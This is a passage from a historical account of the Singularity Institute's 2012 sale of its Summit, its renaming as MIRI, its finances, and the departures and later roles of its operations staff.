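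The institute made less progress on measurable results. In the August newsletter Muehlhauser wrote "Check" beside each of the four priorities, including the Summit, which was still two months away. His evidence for another, "Improved organizational effectiveness", was "Lots of good progress". He admitted being "a bit behind" where he had hoped to be, and blamed the effort that had gone into CFAR. The staff had completed many useful tasks, but finishing a website or database doesn't show what it achieved. Helm's 2014 figures on the advertising showed disappointing results, but they were closer to what Karnofsky had asked for because they measured what the work had achieved.

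Helm, Labenz and Anissimov could do little to close the gap between the institute's aims and its activities. Improving the accounts and website did not produce research on safe AI, and a more ambitious Summit took up more of a small staff's time. Muehlhauser shared Karnofsky's concern. He told supporters in July that he had been fighting for a shift from movement-building to research since he became director, and that spinning off CFAR was a substantial part of that shift.

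## The sale of the Summit, the new name and the departures, from December 2012

Singularity University, a separate education company in California, approached the institute in late 2011 about buying the Singularity Summit, according to MIRI's January 2013 newsletter. The Summit was the institute's largest movement-building project, and Muehlhauser told supporters in July 2012 that he wanted a shift to research. The institute decided to negotiate in mid-2012, and the deal closed that December. Labenz and Anissimov therefore worked on the October Summit while the institute was negotiating to sell the conference.

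Muehlhauser later wrote, in the outreach section of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, that the institute had planned to cut its outreach only if the sale went through. Without a buyer, it would have kept running the Summit. The two jobs therefore depended on whether the Summit sold as well as on Muehlhauser's preference for research.

### What Singularity University bought

Singularity University announced the purchase on 6 December 2012. The two organisations were already linked through Kurzweil, who had co-founded both the Summit and Singularity University and was the university's chancellor. In its press release, Singularity University (2012) outlined plans for a larger conference on the subjects it taught, including energy, medicine, nanotechnology and entrepreneurship. Most of these had little to do with the dangers of AI. Joshua Fox, a research associate of the institute, praised the sale, and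 Timelines quotes his view that the Summit had always been "more SU-like than SI-like".

The company also bought the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. Anissimov's new website had been at that address only since June.

In return, the institute received money and the right to co-produce the Summit "in some succeeding years". About a year later, Muehlhauser wrote that co-production required minimal effort from MIRI, and that Singularity University, which controlled the schedule, had not yet set a date for another Summit. According to Timelines, Singularity University did not continue the conference in its original form.

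Most of the money went into a separate fund for a team of Friendly AI researchers, so the institute could not use it for daily operations. Muehlhauser called it "a sizable chunk of funding", but neither side gave a price in its announcement. The best clue is in the institute's tax filings, which ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* summarises:

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
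|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $756,002 | $664,211 | $1,006,055 | $1,329,419 |
| Programme services | $158,891 | $282,134 | $295,086 | $1,203 |
| Sales of assets | $0 | $0 | $332,324 | $365,806 |
| Total expenses | $644,669 | $955,744 | $1,314,099 | $702,093 |

The institute had little else to sell in 2012, so the $332,324 was probably a payment for the Summit and the brand. If the 2013 figure was a second instalment, the total price was about $698,000. That total is less certain, because the same category can include sales of donated shares or digital currency. In 2014, when MIRI was selling donated digital currency, it recorded a loss of $129,329 in that category.

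"Programme services" are fees a charity earns from its own activities, such as conference tickets. This income almost disappeared after the sale, so most of it must have come from the Summit and perhaps from the rationality workshops that CFAR took over. The 2011 figure is nearly three times the $100,000 or so the institute attributed to Summit tickets that year. Sponsors probably provided some of the difference, which makes it more likely that the 2011 Summit covered its costs.

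The institute gave up nearly $300,000 a year in fees, but its expenses fell by twice as much, partly because CFAR had separated from it. The Summit had also been expensive to run, and selling it does not seem to have caused a budget shortfall.

### Why the institute became MIRI

The institute had to change its name because it had sold the old one. In Singularity University's press release, Muehlhauser said that a new name would prevent "future confusion about the identity of the two organizations". That same month, the institute told its supporters that the change was part of the agreement. On 30 January 2013 it announced that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

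In MIRI's *March Newsletter*, Muehlhauser gave supporters other reasons for the new name. Researchers had told MIRI in its market research that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's work can change, so its name should be general. Muehlhauser added that "MIRI" was easy to spell and pronounce and suited the shift towards technical research.

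These are reasons for choosing this particular name, and they do not conflict with the contract. But Muehlhauser left the contract out of his letter, and a supporter who had missed the December announcement could easily have thought that the institute had changed its name only to appeal to researchers. It might have wanted to do that even without the contract, since the name "Singularity Institute" tied its staff to a contested idea.

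The web address took longer to transfer. MIRI opened its new site, intelligence.org, in February and was still redirecting visitors from singularity.org in early July. Singularity University was running singularity.org by August.

### The turn to research

In December, Muehlhauser described the change to supporters as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He argued that after twelve years spent largely on movement-building, the institute had a big enough community to find qualified researchers and now needed the money to hire them.

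He had an encouraging early result. In November 2012 Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz spent a week in the institute's Berkeley office on a problem in mathematical logic. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The group found a way around part of this obstacle by giving sentences probabilities instead of calling them true or false. They hoped the method would eventually help an AI reason about whether it could trust a modified version of itself. MIRI published a draft in March 2013, and the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours.

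On 11 April MIRI held a party in San Francisco to celebrate its "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute, and two days later it published a strategy with less public outreach. It ran five research workshops between April and December. In the research part of *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI had produced about as much public Friendly AI research that year as in all previous years combined, but the earlier total was small.

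Little of Labenz's and Anissimov's former work remained. In 2013 MIRI hosted two events for its supporters: the April party and a September launch for *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book on the dangers of AI. Muehlhauser estimated that about 65 people attended the first and about 75 the second, and most of the guests were close friends of MIRI. The last Summit had drawn more than 600 people. MIRI invited several major journalists to each event, but neither event led to a major story.

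Muehlhauser thought that general publicity had done less for MIRI than Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well, and donors' answers gave this view some support. In the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), he reported the answers of about 35 people who had each given more than $3,000 in 2013. Twenty-one had first come across MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and four through his Harry Potter story. All other sources combined, including seven years of Summits, accounted for about ten.

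But the survey covered only people who gave after MIRI had sold the conference. Donors who had come through the Summit may have stopped giving by then, and others may have read Yudkowsky first but decided to give after meeting the staff in person. A survey of donors would also miss some of the Summit's influence. Timelines quotes a claim that the conference played "a key causal role" both in getting the physicist Max Tegmark interested in AI risk and in the creation of the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded in 2014.

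### Labenz and Anissimov leave

Labenz moved to Michigan in late 2012. In the January newsletter, Muehlhauser gave the move and the sale of the Summit as the reasons Labenz would not be working for MIRI in 2013.

It is hard to tell which mattered more. The sale ended her work as the Summit's producer, but MIRI still needed someone to run its operations. Distance would not necessarily have stopped her from doing that, because Malo Bourgon did much of this work in 2013 before he moved to Berkeley. MIRI seems to have had no chief operating officer for the next three years, so it may not have wanted a separate executive for operations after selling the conference.

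Anissimov left in January 2013. Muehlhauser attributed his departure to the sale and "some major changes to MIRI's public communications strategy". His farewell did not describe the changes, but his later review suggests that MIRI put less effort into reaching the general public and more into people who already cared about careful reasoning or effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. This left little for a media director to do. In March, Anissimov still supported MIRI's mission and continued to volunteer there.

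Neither departure looks like an emergency measure to save money. The institute's net assets rose from $430,443 at the end of 2011 to $752,290 a year later, although it had set aside most of the sale money for researchers. In 2013 MIRI took in about $1 million more than it spent. Muehlhauser could not have counted on that surplus in January, but by the end of the year MIRI could have afforded to keep both posts.

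Muehlhauser's farewells are warm, as an employer's usually are, and contain no criticism. He said Labenz and Vassar were chiefly responsible for building the Summit into a "top-notch event". He called Labenz dependable and trustworthy, and said she had played a significant role in making the institute a mature organisation that "has its act together".

He thanked Anissimov for working very hard on the Summit and the 2012 reforms, and for helping him understand the community's history and culture when he first arrived. Anissimov had also taken on public communications "of his own accord" when he saw a gap. This fits Vassar's role as press contact in 2009.

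The farewells also help to show how the staff had divided the work. Anissimov co-organised the Summit, but Muehlhauser gave Labenz more credit for it. In a separate letter of thanks, Muehlhauser credited Vassar with helping to get the institute into "many top media outlets". He did not connect Anissimov with any particular coverage. Vassar may therefore have been at least as responsible as Anissimov for the press attention listed in Anissimov's biography.

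### Helm stays

Helm's work continued after the sale because MIRI still had to raise money for its daily operations. The institute opened its winter fundraiser the day Singularity University announced the purchase. MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012) offered to match donations up to $115,000 until 5 January 2013. The matching money came from eight backers, including Edwin Evans, Rob Zahra and the board member Kevin Fischer.

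Donors gave more slowly than in the two previous summers, when they had met higher targets two days early. They had given $93,000 by the January newsletter, and the institute had moved the deadline to 20 January. They reached the target by then, which brought the total to $230,000 with matching funds. CFAR was planning its own fundraiser at around the same time, so some supporters may have divided their money between the two.

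Helm became deputy director sometime between July 2012, when he signed the first newsletter as director of development, and March 2013. The new title came with a wider job, and that spring he published a list of courses for people who wanted to work on MIRI's technical problems, with textbooks, online classes and suitable courses at four American universities. In December, in the operations part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013), Muehlhauser named only himself and Helm as MIRI's executives.

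Helm also still dealt with donors. *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (2013), which announced the next winter's appeal, directed donors' questions to him. One donor who had just posted a cheque for $10,000 commented that they were happier with MIRI than ever, and praised its workshops and contact with academics.

MIRI's fundraising income in the year from March 2013 was about 75 per cent higher than in the year before. Most of the increase came from one gift of digital currency, worth $525,000, from the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Without it, the increase would have been closer to 20 per cent. Muehlhauser also cautioned against comparing the two years, because some people had previously bought Summit tickets instead of donating and others had since switched their gifts to CFAR.

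Helm's 2012 plan to give most of the work to volunteers and hourly contractors had mixed results. More than 450 people had signed up on the volunteer website by December 2013, but they did only about 25 hours of work a month in total. Many projects moved slowly or not at all, and Muehlhauser was unsure whether the site had been worth the trouble. MIRI's contractors worked more than 2,500 hours that year, roughly eight times as many as the volunteers.

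It is unclear when Helm left MIRI. The latest post on his author page is about Silicon Valley Gives, a day of donations to local charities on 6 May 2014. The 2014 tax filing lists Muehlhauser and the board members but not Helm, though a charity does not have to list every senior employee. In April 2014 Muehlhauser asked people who were considering large gifts to write to him directly, and said he would spend more of his time on fundraising. Helm may have been doing less of it by then, or MIRI may have needed more help to reach its target of $1.7 million.

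### Who took over operations

Another member of MIRI's operations staff, Ioven Fables, left in the spring of 2013 after joining the previous summer. Fables left because the move to technical research meant that MIRI no longer needed a full-time executive assistant. Muehlhauser and Helm took on much of the remaining work.

Muehlhauser had run the on-site logistics for some of the research workshops himself to make sure they went well, and he later concluded that he should have delegated more of that work. After selling its conference, MIRI still had to house visitors and prepare rooms, but it no longer had an experienced event organiser. Muehlhauser also thought he should have looked harder for technically skilled operations staff in 2012 and given Bourgon more responsibility sooner.

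Bourgon had joined in 2012 after a master's degree in engineering at the University of Guelph, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Malo Bourgon*. He began as a contractor and joined the full-time staff near the end of that year, about when Labenz left. By late 2013, with help from Alex Vermeer, he was testing and introducing most of MIRI's operational improvements, including a working payroll system and software for tracking the hours each project took. Muehlhauser said that getting things done had become noticeably easier than in mid-2012, when a simple task might require four documents that did not yet exist.

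MIRI promoted Bourgon from programme management analyst to chief operating officer in March 2016. That year was the first for which MIRI had a full outside audit. It was also the first in which donations passed $2 million, the level at which Yudkowsky had said audits were expected. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists only accountants' reviews, which are less thorough, for 2012 to 2015.

Bourgon became chief executive in 2023, on a trial basis from February and officially in June. MIRI said he had already been running the organisation day to day for many years while Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015, concentrated on research and strategy. Vermeer took over as chief operating officer.

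### Labenz's later work

Labenz returned to organising conferences. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, she recalled applying for two jobs in 2015 and taking both. One was head of US operations at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the other was an events post at a related organisation that later merged into it. The hiring manager for the events post told her it would have stayed empty if she had turned it down.

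In June 2026 her forum profile still listed her as head of events at the Centre. She has organised EA Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference, which, according to Timelines, inherited some of the Summit's characteristics.
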